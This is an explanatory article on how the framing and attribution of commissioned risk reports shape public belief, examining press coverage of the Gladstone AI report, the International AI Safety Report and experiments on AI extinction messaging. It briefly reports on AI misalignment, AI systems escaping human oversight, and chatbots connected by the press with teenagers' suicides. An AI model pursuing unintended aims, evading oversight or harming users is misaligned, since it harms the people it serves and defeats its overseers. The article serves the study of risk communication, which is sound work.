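# How the framing of commissioned risk reports changes public and elite belief

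## Commissioned risk reports, framing and how belief is measured

A commissioned risk report assesses a danger. One body, the sponsor, orders or pays for the report, and another body or panel writes it. Governments commission such reports on artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics and many other hazards, usually because officials want technical advice from outside their own department.

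Most people who form an opinion about a commissioned risk report never open it. They see a headline, a sentence from the summary or a politician's complaint, and may learn at the same time who paid for the report. Their beliefs therefore depend partly on choices about presentation, some of them made by people who did not write the report. Communication scholars and political scientists have studied these choices for decades, mostly with short texts rather than whole reports.

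### From contract to reader

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a non-governmental body that advises mainly federal agencies. According to their published account, *Our Study Process*, a study begins when staff and the sponsor agree on a "statement of task", the set of questions that a committee of experts must answer. Sponsors have no control over the conduct of the study after that, so the statement of task is their main chance to shape it. This is also the first step at which framing can affect a study. If a ministry asked one committee how likely a leak from a high-security laboratory is, and another how such laboratories can work safely, the two committees could read the same literature and still write very different reports. The Academies sometimes turn a study down because they consider it "inappropriately framed".

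Commissioned reports also differ in who writes them. The Academies appoint unpaid experts, who deliberate in private and must answer written comments from outside reviewers. The sponsor receives the finished text and cannot suggest changes. Companies write other commissioned reports under ordinary contracts, as the small firm Gladstone AI did with the Gladstone report on advanced AI for the US State Department.

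Contract reports often carry a disclaimer. In the US defence contracting rules (DFARS), *Acknowledgment of Support and Disclaimer* (1995) requires contractors to name the agency that supported their work. In anything other than a scientific journal article, they must also say that the opinions "do not necessarily reflect the views of" that agency. A short headline can link the government to the findings by calling the report "government-commissioned" and omit the disclaimer that distances the government from them.

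A report's summary is especially important because so few people read further. The UN secretariat produced 1,100 reports in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025). The most popular 5% drew more than 5,500 downloads each, while one in five drew fewer than 1,000. Secretary-General António Guterres added that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading", according to NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*. The National Academies seem aware of the summary's importance, since their *Principles and practices that guide our work* lists titles and summaries among the matters that may need extra institutional review, alongside classified information and legal questions.

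After the summary, the sponsor or the authors choose between a press release, which reaches every newsroom at once, and an exclusive, which lets a single outlet write the first headline. Editors then decide what to lead with. In spring 2007 the trustees of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, published yearly financial estimates that triggered a formal funding warning for the first time. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, counted 54 newspaper and television stories over the five weeks around the announcement. Nearly all of them appeared in the week starting on the day of the announcement, and nearly all led with the warning. Politicians react last, which gives journalists a reason for a second round of stories, often with a different account of what the problem is.

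### Framing and agenda-setting

The most widely used definition of framing comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", so that the text promotes a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A risk report can do all four. Its writers may define the problem as accidents or misuse, blame careless firms or weak regulators, judge the conduct of either, and recommend licences or research money. Entman stressed that omissions can guide readers as much as inclusions do. A report on laboratory leaks that leaves out the vaccines those laboratories developed has a frame, even if every sentence in it is true.

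Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

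Those two descriptions are logically equivalent, which is rare outside a laboratory. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complain that many supposed framing studies change a message's content along with its presentation, so that "framing" comes to cover nearly all persuasion. They have a point, and it applies to risk reports because "AI could end the human species" and "AI could cost jobs" describe different dangers. A reader who becomes more worried after the first headline may be responding rationally to the news that some experts fear extinction. Entman's definition covers changes in both content and presentation because it includes selection, so a framing effect in his sense doesn't prove that anyone has been fooled.

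Agenda-setting, unlike framing, is the link between how much the media emphasize an issue and how important their audience thinks it is. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe the difference as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". A week of front-page coverage of a pandemic report may move pandemics up the public's list of concerns without changing how people understand the danger. They also suggest, more tentatively, that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, whereas framing probably requires the reader to pay attention. If so, people who only glimpse a headline are more likely to change their priorities than their understanding of the issue.

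"Salience" has two meanings here. Entman uses it for how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is. In agenda-setting research and opinion polling, it means how important people consider an issue compared with others, and this is the sense that matters when researchers measure a report's effects.

### The parts of credibility

Credibility is how far readers judge a source or a report to be competent, unbiased and accurate. A source can rate highly on one of these qualities and poorly on another. For example, readers may accept that a chemical company's toxicologists know its product best, but still expect their assessment of it to be biased.

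The National Academies choose committee members for expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest, and send the draft report to outside experts who check whether the evidence supports the findings. Their rules define a conflict of interest as an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict, because the Academies expect members to have opinions and try to balance them.

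Readers may not draw the line in the same place. Someone who learns that a panel's chair once campaigned for a ban may dismiss the whole panel, whatever its financial declarations show. Readers also start with different levels of trust, a point reflected in the title of one study of how Americans perceive scientists' credibility, *There is not one public*. People also tend to trust an official inquiry more when they already find its conclusion acceptable, a pattern known as conditional credibility.

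### One report, several outcomes

Researchers can't test whether a report changed minds until they decide which answers count as a change, and that choice can reverse their conclusion.

In an invented example, a health ministry pays a university panel to assess accidents at laboratories that the ministry itself licenses. Researchers recruit 1,000 adults and give them all the same short news item. Half see the headline "Panel reviews laboratory safety", and the other half see "Laboratory leak could kill millions, ministry's own experts warn". Everyone then answers six questions.

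| Outcome | Answer that the researchers count | Plain headline | Alarming headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability | A serious leak is likely within 20 years | 30% | 32% |
| Worry | Fairly or very worried about a leak | 44% | 52% |
| Salience | Laboratory safety is among the country's top problems | 6% | 7% |
| Policy support | Favours stricter licences | 61% | 63% |
| Trust in the report | Believes the panel's findings | 55% | 51% |
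| Trust in the sponsor | Trusts the ministry on safety | 47% | 38% |

The alarming headline raises worry by eight points and lowers trust in the ministry by nine, perhaps because readers blame the ministry for licensing the laboratories that now frighten them. It hardly changes how likely readers think a leak is, which makes sense because the headline was about how bad a leak could be, not how often leaks happen. These results would please a campaigner who wanted attention for the issue, but not the ministry's press office.

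Real experiments show similar splits. In a 2025 study of climate sceptics, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 people read either an article on climate change or an unrelated one. Belief that climate change is urgent rose by 0.230 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) among those who read the climate article. An index that combined beliefs with policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.072. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, facts about the scientific consensus changed beliefs in the short run but did not increase support for policy action or willingness to donate real money.

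The same message can raise trust among some readers and lower it among others. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that a message about scientific consensus increased trust in climate scientists overall, compared with a group that had seen only misinformation, but trust fell among participants who strongly supported free markets.

### How a survey experiment works

The invented study above is a survey experiment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for researchers, describes the method as an experiment inside a survey, in which each respondent sees a version chosen at random. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. With 500 people in each group, both groups should have roughly equal numbers of anxious people, ministry employees and tabloid readers, so a large difference in the answers must come from the headline.

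The treatment effect is the average difference between the groups. For worry it is 52 minus 44, or 8 percentage points. Some of that could still be luck, since chance might have put a few more worriers in one group. To find out how much, researchers calculate the standard error, the typical size of such accidents:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or about 3.1 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, here about 6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a true effect of about 2 to 14 points. With only 100 people per group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same 8-point difference would be compatible with no effect.

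Someone who tests six outcomes has six chances of a false alarm. If the headline had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Careful researchers therefore announce their main outcome before they collect the data.

### From the experiment to the news

A sound experiment shows how a text affects the people who read it, but a published report may not affect a whole country in the same way. Barabas and Jerit used the Medicare warning to compare the two effects directly. The trustees' report was a routine official publication rather than a commissioned study, but it was an expert warning that reached the public through the news.

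Shortly before the announcement, the two political scientists gave a random group of Americans a few sentences with the key facts about Medicare's finances. In one of their two surveys, 40% of that group then said Medicare was in crisis, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. After the real announcement, the researchers surveyed the group that had read nothing a second time, and the figure was still 29%.

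Much of the gap probably comes from forced exposure. Survey respondents had the text on the screen, whereas citizens in April 2007 could easily miss it among reports of Boris Yeltsin's death and a row over dismissed US attorneys. Barabas and Jerit therefore looked separately at people whose main news source had carried the facts. These people had become better at naming Medicare as the programme that would run short of money first. Their belief in a crisis rose by an estimated 8 points relative to everyone else, but the standard error was also 8 points, so the estimate is very imprecise. The groups were small, and the study had only a 54% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the experiment. In the second survey, which used education as a stand-in for exposure, the estimated effect on beliefs was slightly negative. The evidence that news of the warning taught some people a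 fact is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it did not change their beliefs is weaker than the unchanged 29% suggests.

Effects also fade over time and weaken when people see opposing messages. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), by Ethan Porter, Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Wood, reports a study with four rounds of interviews, the last of which had 2,898 participants. Science articles made beliefs about the climate more accurate, but Porter called the gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study*, a university news item, and said that sceptical articles all but eliminated them. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment with 2,167 participants in which a message about expert consensus raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. A rival message disputing the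 consensus cancelled the gain.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. A contested report is also subject to competing frames, so the usual single-frame experiment probably overstates the effect of one headline. But such experiments also leave out repetition, and a phrase that people hear every day for a month might have more effect than one they read once.

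A poll taken after a report comes out can also reflect everything else in the news. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* describes polls in which the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010. A similar British figure fell from 91% in 2005 to 78% in 2010. Nicholas Pidgeon, who ran the British research, attributed the fall to several causes, including fatigue with the issue, the financial crisis and more prominent sceptical politics. The polls alone cannot show how much each of these contributed, or how much any single document did.

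Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't is no better, because the two groups differed beforehand. In March, before the trustees had published anything, college graduates were already 9 points more likely than other respondents to answer the factual question correctly. In the second Medicare survey, after the announcement, the gap was about 18 points. An analyst with only the second survey might attribute all 18 points to the news coverage.

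## Two government-commissioned AI reports: Gladstone and the International AI Safety Report

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person American company, published a report on the dangers of advanced AI. The US State Department had paid for it. Journalists in the United States, Britain and Australia quoted the report's phrase "extinction-level threat". Within two days some headlines presented the warning as the department's own, although the authors had stated on the first page that it was not. The International AI Safety Report covers many of the same dangers, but about thirty countries nominated advisers to it and its authors recommend no policies.

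### How the State Department came to pay for the Gladstone report

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for dealing with them. Late in 2021 the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. After more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

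The U.S. Department of State's notice, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (26 October 2022), offered up to $250,000 for an assessment of the "proliferation and security risks associated with advanced AI". Bidders also had to cover accidents, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The notice lists the award as a cooperative agreement, a kind of federal funding in which the agency normally stays involved in the work, though press reports call it a contract.

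The department had therefore asked for an account of risks, and it had heard Gladstone's views before choosing the firm. This was not improper, since the competition was open and firms often win government work after briefing officials. But a reader who knows only that the government ordered a study that found catastrophic risks may assume the department asked a more open question and chose a less committed author than it did.

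Gladstone seems to have wanted to stress how early its report was commissioned. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a description, apparently the company's own, that dates the commission to October 2022, "a month before ChatGPT was released". The notice inviting bids was dated October, but bidding stayed open until 28 November, two days before ChatGPT appeared.

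The three authors, the Harris brothers and the former Defense Department official Mark Beall, spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials from three governments, staff of cloud computing companies and AI safety organisations, and contacts at the leading AI companies. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the team had also sought out sceptics of AI risk and asked government weapons specialists to attack its analysis. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and released it on 11 March.

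### What the authors proposed

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) divided its plan into five "lines of effort". The government would first impose temporary safeguards and tighter controls on the AI supply chain. It would also prepare officials for AI emergencies and pay for safety research. Congress would later create a regulatory agency with the power to license AI development, and would establish civil and criminal liability for harm. Finally, the United States would seek international law on AI and an international agency to check compliance.

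The most controversial proposals concerned training, the computing-heavy process that produces a model. According to Time, the Gladstone report recommended that Congress outlaw training above a certain amount of computing power and require permission above a lower amount. It also recommended that the authorities "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and possibly punishing violations with jail.

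How strict this would be depends on where the limits are set. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) found that the report's illustrative figures put the outright ban at 10²⁵ operations and above. He cited an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which would put a product already on sale above the limit. A reply to his review on the report's behalf said that every number was only an example. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the figures as proposals anyway, and that a warning to that effect should appear wherever someone might see a number on its own.

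He was right to worry about phrases that could be separated from their context. The report proposed a liability regime that "could include" emergency powers for dangerous AI incidents, but the Daily Mail wrote in the headline of *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat* that the US government "must be given" such powers.

### The sentence about extinction

CNN's Matt Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, reported the claim that, in a worst case, the leading AI systems could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". Both "could" and "in a worst case" qualify the claim. A worst-case scenario describes what might happen under the most damaging assumptions and is not a forecast, so someone could accept the claim and still think extinction very unlikely.

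The phrase is missing from the report's thirteen-page executive summary. Apart from the title of a news article in the bibliography, the summary mentions extinction only in a footnote, where Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as ranging "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". In the main text of the summary, which is about national security, they compare AI to weapons of mass destruction and warn that rivals could steal American models. Someone who read only the headlines would instead see extinction presented as the main finding.

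This is framing by selection, in Entman's sense, and it requires no misquotation. Editors had good reason to pick the phrase, because a government-funded document that discussed human extinction was much more newsworthy than one that called for an "AI Observatory". In interviews, the authors were calmer than the coverage. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that "we can't be certain", that the risks could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction if people managed them badly, and that the aim was not to stop AI development.

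The evidence for the gravest claim was thin, as the authors partly admitted. In *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg, who reviewed the full document for the financial news site TheStreet, quotes them as conceding that they had "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would be dangerous, and none that it would be safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could match or outdo people at most tasks. The authors relied instead on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems.

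Gladstone asked people at leading AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers in its report ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan repeated Gladstone's caution that these estimates were informal and probably biased. Edouard or Jeremie Harris (Krietzberg gives only the surname) later added on social media that only five to ten people had answered. Mowshowitz pointed out that a catastrophe is very different from extinction, and said he would find the same figures "crazy high" for extinction. A hurried reader could easily combine the 200 interviews, the 20% and the extinction headline, and wrongly conclude that a survey of 200 experts had put the risk of human extinction at up to one in five.

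### From "government-commissioned" to "State Dept"

The Gladstone report states on its first page that it was produced "for review by" the State Department and that the views in it "do not reflect the views of" the department or the US government. This is firmer than the usual disclaimer in defence contracts, "do not necessarily reflect", which leaves open the possibility that the sponsor agrees.

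Time's headline ended with "Government-Commissioned Report Says", and CNN's with "State Dept.-commissioned report warns". Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* also distinguished the sponsor from the author, though none of the three headlines named Gladstone. Other headlines left out such wording and presented the report as the government's own. The Daily Mail's ended with "warns State Department report", and the commentary site Hot Air published *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024).

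The Florida radio station WIOD went further with its headline *State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat* (2024), which presents the department as the speaker. The web address of an article by the technology site TweakTown contains the words "US government warns", although the article itself says "commissioned by the US State Department". The entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot used the strongest verb in its headline, *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report*. "Confirmed" suggests that officials had investigated an existing claim and found it true.

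Lack of space is enough to explain why headlines left out a word as long as "commissioned", so there is no need to suspect an agenda. WIOD published only a day after Time, so the attribution did not become inaccurate gradually as outlets repeated the story. Most of the articles gave a more accurate account below the headline. The Daily Mail used "commissioned" in its first subheading and quoted the disclaimer further down. WIOD also opened correctly, but then falsely stated that the department had "compiled the report".

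Attribution can also become firmer because a journalist has checked it. 9News' *AI Could Pose 'Extinction-level' Threat to Humans and the US Must Intervene*, which seems to be an earlier version of Egan's story, opens by referring to a report "that its authors said was commissioned by" the State Department. The version with the department's confirmation omits "its authors said".

News coverage dropped "in the worst case" even faster than "commissioned". Time had the phrase in its first sentence but not in its headline, and several outlets left it out of their articles too. Common Dreams (2024), a progressive news site, kept only the qualifier "could". It also embedded a post by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, that said the report had "identified" security risks "including" an extinction-level threat. The table compares how the articles themselves qualified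 the claim.

| Outlet | Qualification in the article |
|---|---|
| Time | could, in the worst case |
| Egan (CNN) | could, in a worst case |
| Common Dreams | could |
| Giant Freakin Robot | could |
| Krietzberg (TheStreet) | could, if AI remains unregulated |
| TweakTown | a chance, if the government does not adopt the measures |
| Daily Mail | none: the technology "poses" the threat, its authors claim |

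The versions from TheStreet and TweakTown are still conditional, but the condition has changed from "in the worst case" to "if it remains unregulated". The first phrase places extinction at the far end of a range of outcomes, while the second makes the danger depend on whether Congress acts, which builds the report's remedy into the description of the risk. A reader who opposes regulation therefore has more reason to reject the second version. Experiments on extinction wording can test how much such differences matter to readers.

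### An exclusive with the authors' help

Time labelled its story an exclusive and told readers that it had obtained the report before publication. The story was not a leak, since Gladstone published the report on the same Monday, posted a video about the findings and gave interviews to Time and other outlets. Time did not name who supplied its early copy, but the Harris brothers discussed the recommendations at length with its reporter. An exclusive like this also gives one newsroom time to read a long document.

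The word "obtained" can still suggest secrecy. Fox Business described the document as "obtained by TIME Magazine" without adding that it was about to be published, and Hot Air reproduced the passage. But neither outlet called the report secret, whereas newspapers had used that word for a climate scenario written for the Pentagon, so the Gladstone case is at most a weak example of leak framing. The executive summary was freely available, but Mowshowitz had to request the full text. This probably made the summary and the press coverage even more important than usual.

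### How experts, officials and campaigners reacted

Time sent a summary of the proposed training ban to Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen thought it "extremely unlikely" that the US government would adopt it without "some kind of exogenous shock". Existing policy used computing thresholds to trigger extra reporting and regulation, but not to make training illegal. Allen was forecasting the politics rather than assessing the danger, and he expressed some sympathy for the authors' concern about open models.

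Common Dreams then attached Allen's sentence to the plan for a new federal agency and limits on AI's growth. TweakTown placed it directly after the proposed ban on open-source models, though Allen had made a different point about that ban, that developers might move to Europe. Readers of the three outlets could come away with three different ideas of what Allen had rejected.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave Krietzberg a mixed verdict: "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He liked the plan to secure the AI supply chain and thought all five lines of effort offered useful directions. He also thought AGI was a long way off, doubted that laws could control AI, and said people should not ignore harms such as bias and deepfakes. Because Bader largely approved of the report's proposals without accepting the main justification for them,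 a survey that used support for AI regulation as a measure of belief in extinction risk would misclassify him.

Krietzberg's article also includes harsher criticism from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who denies that there is any science in AI extinction risk. But he said this the year before, about the general argument, so he could not have been responding to Gladstone. Mowshowitz's criticism is more telling because he already believed most of what the authors were trying to prove. He thought a government-backed report could help newcomers take the subject seriously, but judged this one "a failure" at convincing an informed sceptic. For example, the authors quoted worried employees of AI companies without saying what share of their 200 contacts felt the same way.

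The sponsor's name appears to have impressed some readers. Control AI, a campaign group, found it "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels", although the department had publicly done no more than pay for the work. A commentator at Hot Air thought the report deserved attention but saw the federal connection as a reason for doubt, and wouldn't trust most people in Washington "to manage a lemonade stand", let alone an AI agency. Two reactions prove little about readers in general, but they suggest that government sponsorship can make a report more credible to some readers and less credible to others.

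The department did not answer Time's several requests for comment. An official later confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the report, and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. The White House responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI. Time also asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors, and received no reply. The report was originally commissioned to inform that decision, so the most direct evidence of its effect on its sponsor is missing.

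On the day of publication Beall, who had by then left Gladstone, launched Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that planned to raise millions of dollars to influence elections. It wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone existed to give the government advice "independent of big tech or groups with ideological biases". Beall's opinions would not count as a conflict of interest under the National Academies' rules, but readers may be less forgiving of an author who moves straight from assessing a danger to campaigning about it.

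Time noted that Gladstone, which earns money by briefing officials on AI, recommended that the government invest heavily in teaching officials about AI. The recommendation may be sound, but Gladstone's financial interest in it fits the Academies' definition of a conflict of interest quite well.

### Nobody seems to have measured the effect

No published poll or experiment appears to have measured whether the Gladstone report changed anyone's beliefs. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* describes a survey of 1,114 people on 25 and 26 March 2024, two weeks after the report's release. Like the polls on global warming, this single survey cannot isolate one document's effect.

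The report may also have had little room to increase the share of Americans who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. According to earlier polling by the same institute, which advocates AI oversight, more than 80% already believed this. The report could still have changed how likely or urgent they thought such an event was.

The headlines would make a good experiment. Researchers could randomly show people one of four, crossing the attribution ("government-commissioned report" or "State Dept") with the strength of the claim ("could, in the worst case, pose" or "poses"), and then ask separately about the danger, the report and the department. If about half of people agreed with a given statement, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two attributions would require

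2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

for each attribution, or about 3,100 in all. Finding out whether the stronger claim makes 5 points more difference under the department's name would take four times as many, roughly 12,500, because researchers would have to compare two differences, each based on smaller groups. Many survey experiments are too small for that, so a study that found no such interaction might simply have missed it.

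### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments backed the idea of a shared scientific assessment, and Britain, the host, commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version followed in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another international AI summit. The British government provides the secretariat.

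The sponsors had a say in who advised on the report. For the 2025 edition, thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated representatives to an advisory panel. Bengio led a separate group of writers. In all, 96 experts contributed, and the independent experts had the final say over the content. Unlike at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments did not approve the summary line by line.

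With so many contributors, the writers could not present one view of the gravest dangers and did not try to. The 2025 edition describes three opinions on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight. Some experts find it implausible, others expect it, and a third group thinks it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. This range of opinions is harder for a newspaper to use than the phrase "extinction-level threat". It also makes it harder for a journalist to attribute one alarming opinion to the whole panel, let alone to its sponsors.

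Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies because their task was to summarise the science and leave the choices to governments. This probably made broad support easier, since China, Britain and the United States could accept a survey of evidence more readily than a licensing law. They do describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while governments that wait for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. Harris and colleagues faced the same dilemma and favoured early action. Readers who disliked their proposed ban had a reason to doubt their account of the risk as well, a problem that Bengio and colleagues avoided.

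Not every government backed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, even though the report stayed out of policy. Time reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back it, after backing the first, and that Bengio had confirmed this. Britain, China and the European Union were among its supporters. The American decision need not mean that officials had found a mistake, but it led Time to run a headline about the report's sponsors instead of its findings.

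Other reporters also looked for something more concrete than a balanced survey of evidence. In January 2025 the Guardian led one of its stories with Bengio's concern about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model had just shaken stock markets. A year later the newspaper listed takeaways from the second edition and put deepfakes and AI companions in the headline.

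## Extinction language about AI: experiments and polls

In February 2024, a month before the Gladstone report made headlines, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, began testing how readers respond to news that AI could wipe out humanity. They wanted to check the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Researchers call these harms immediate risks, and they call dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future existential risks.

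### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits, or none. Each item was a headline with its opening lines. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' items would differ in topic but not in writing style.

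Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

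| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
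| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential disaster. The increase was 6 to 7% of the scale's range on the five-point scale, but only about 3% on the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after the adjustment. This effect is fairly small, given that participants saw five alarming items in a row, more than most people would read about a single report.

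The capability rating is also hard to interpret. Participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this question might mix likelihood with impact. Someone who gives a higher rating may think extinction is more likely, or may only have learned that experts consider it possible. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a headline with "could" in it is about possibility.

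The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms is mixed but mostly reassuring. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than people who had read nothing did, though part of this effect may come from reading any alarming news about AI. In Study 3, participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, though about equal in impact.

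In Study 2, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, a drop that only just missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not repeat that result. Its estimate of +0.11 (unadjusted p = 0.45) implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% range from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. Any drop among Americans like those in Study 3 is probably less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated one from each category.

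These experiments seriously weaken the claim that extinction talk makes ordinary readers care less about present harms. They do not test whether it draws the attention of editors, legislators and funders away from those harms. Survey participants can call two dangers serious without giving anything up, but a parliament that spends a week on one AI bill has a week less for another. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who issued the warning, so their results apply to the extinction language in reports like Gladstone's but not to the effect of the government's name on the cover.

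### A test of which messages make people act

People who think AI is dangerous won't necessarily do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff).

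Messages about jobs scored best and messages about children also scored well, while messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. These scores can help a campaigner choose a single message, but they are not treatment effects like those in the table above, because the researchers randomised only which messages appeared together. They did not compare people who had read about extinction with people who had not, or record what anyone did afterwards.

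MaxDiff scores are also relative, so they don't show how many of the six themes would make people sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

With only three one-sentence messages per theme, one message can greatly lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real lowered the average for mental health. Without it, respondents would have picked that theme as most and least compelling about equally often. Three sentences are also a small sample of the ways to mention extinction. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

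All four authors work for campaigning or policy organisations. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. All four take the risk of extinction seriously, but they want to campaign on jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety tests, would also reduce catastrophic risks. So they had a strategy to defend, but no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

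### Why might extinction messages be weak?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological explanations but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The most dramatic explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they may dismiss a warning that everyone could die. The message test gives a reason to doubt this explanation, because death was central to one of the most effective themes. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had connected with chatbots. Readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also moved towards the extinction warning on average.

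The theory is also in doubt outside AI. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook, Ebersole and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic terror management experiment in 21 laboratories and did not find the predicted effect, though some supporters of the theory dispute the analysis. People also seem willing to discuss human extinction with pollsters. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of it, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

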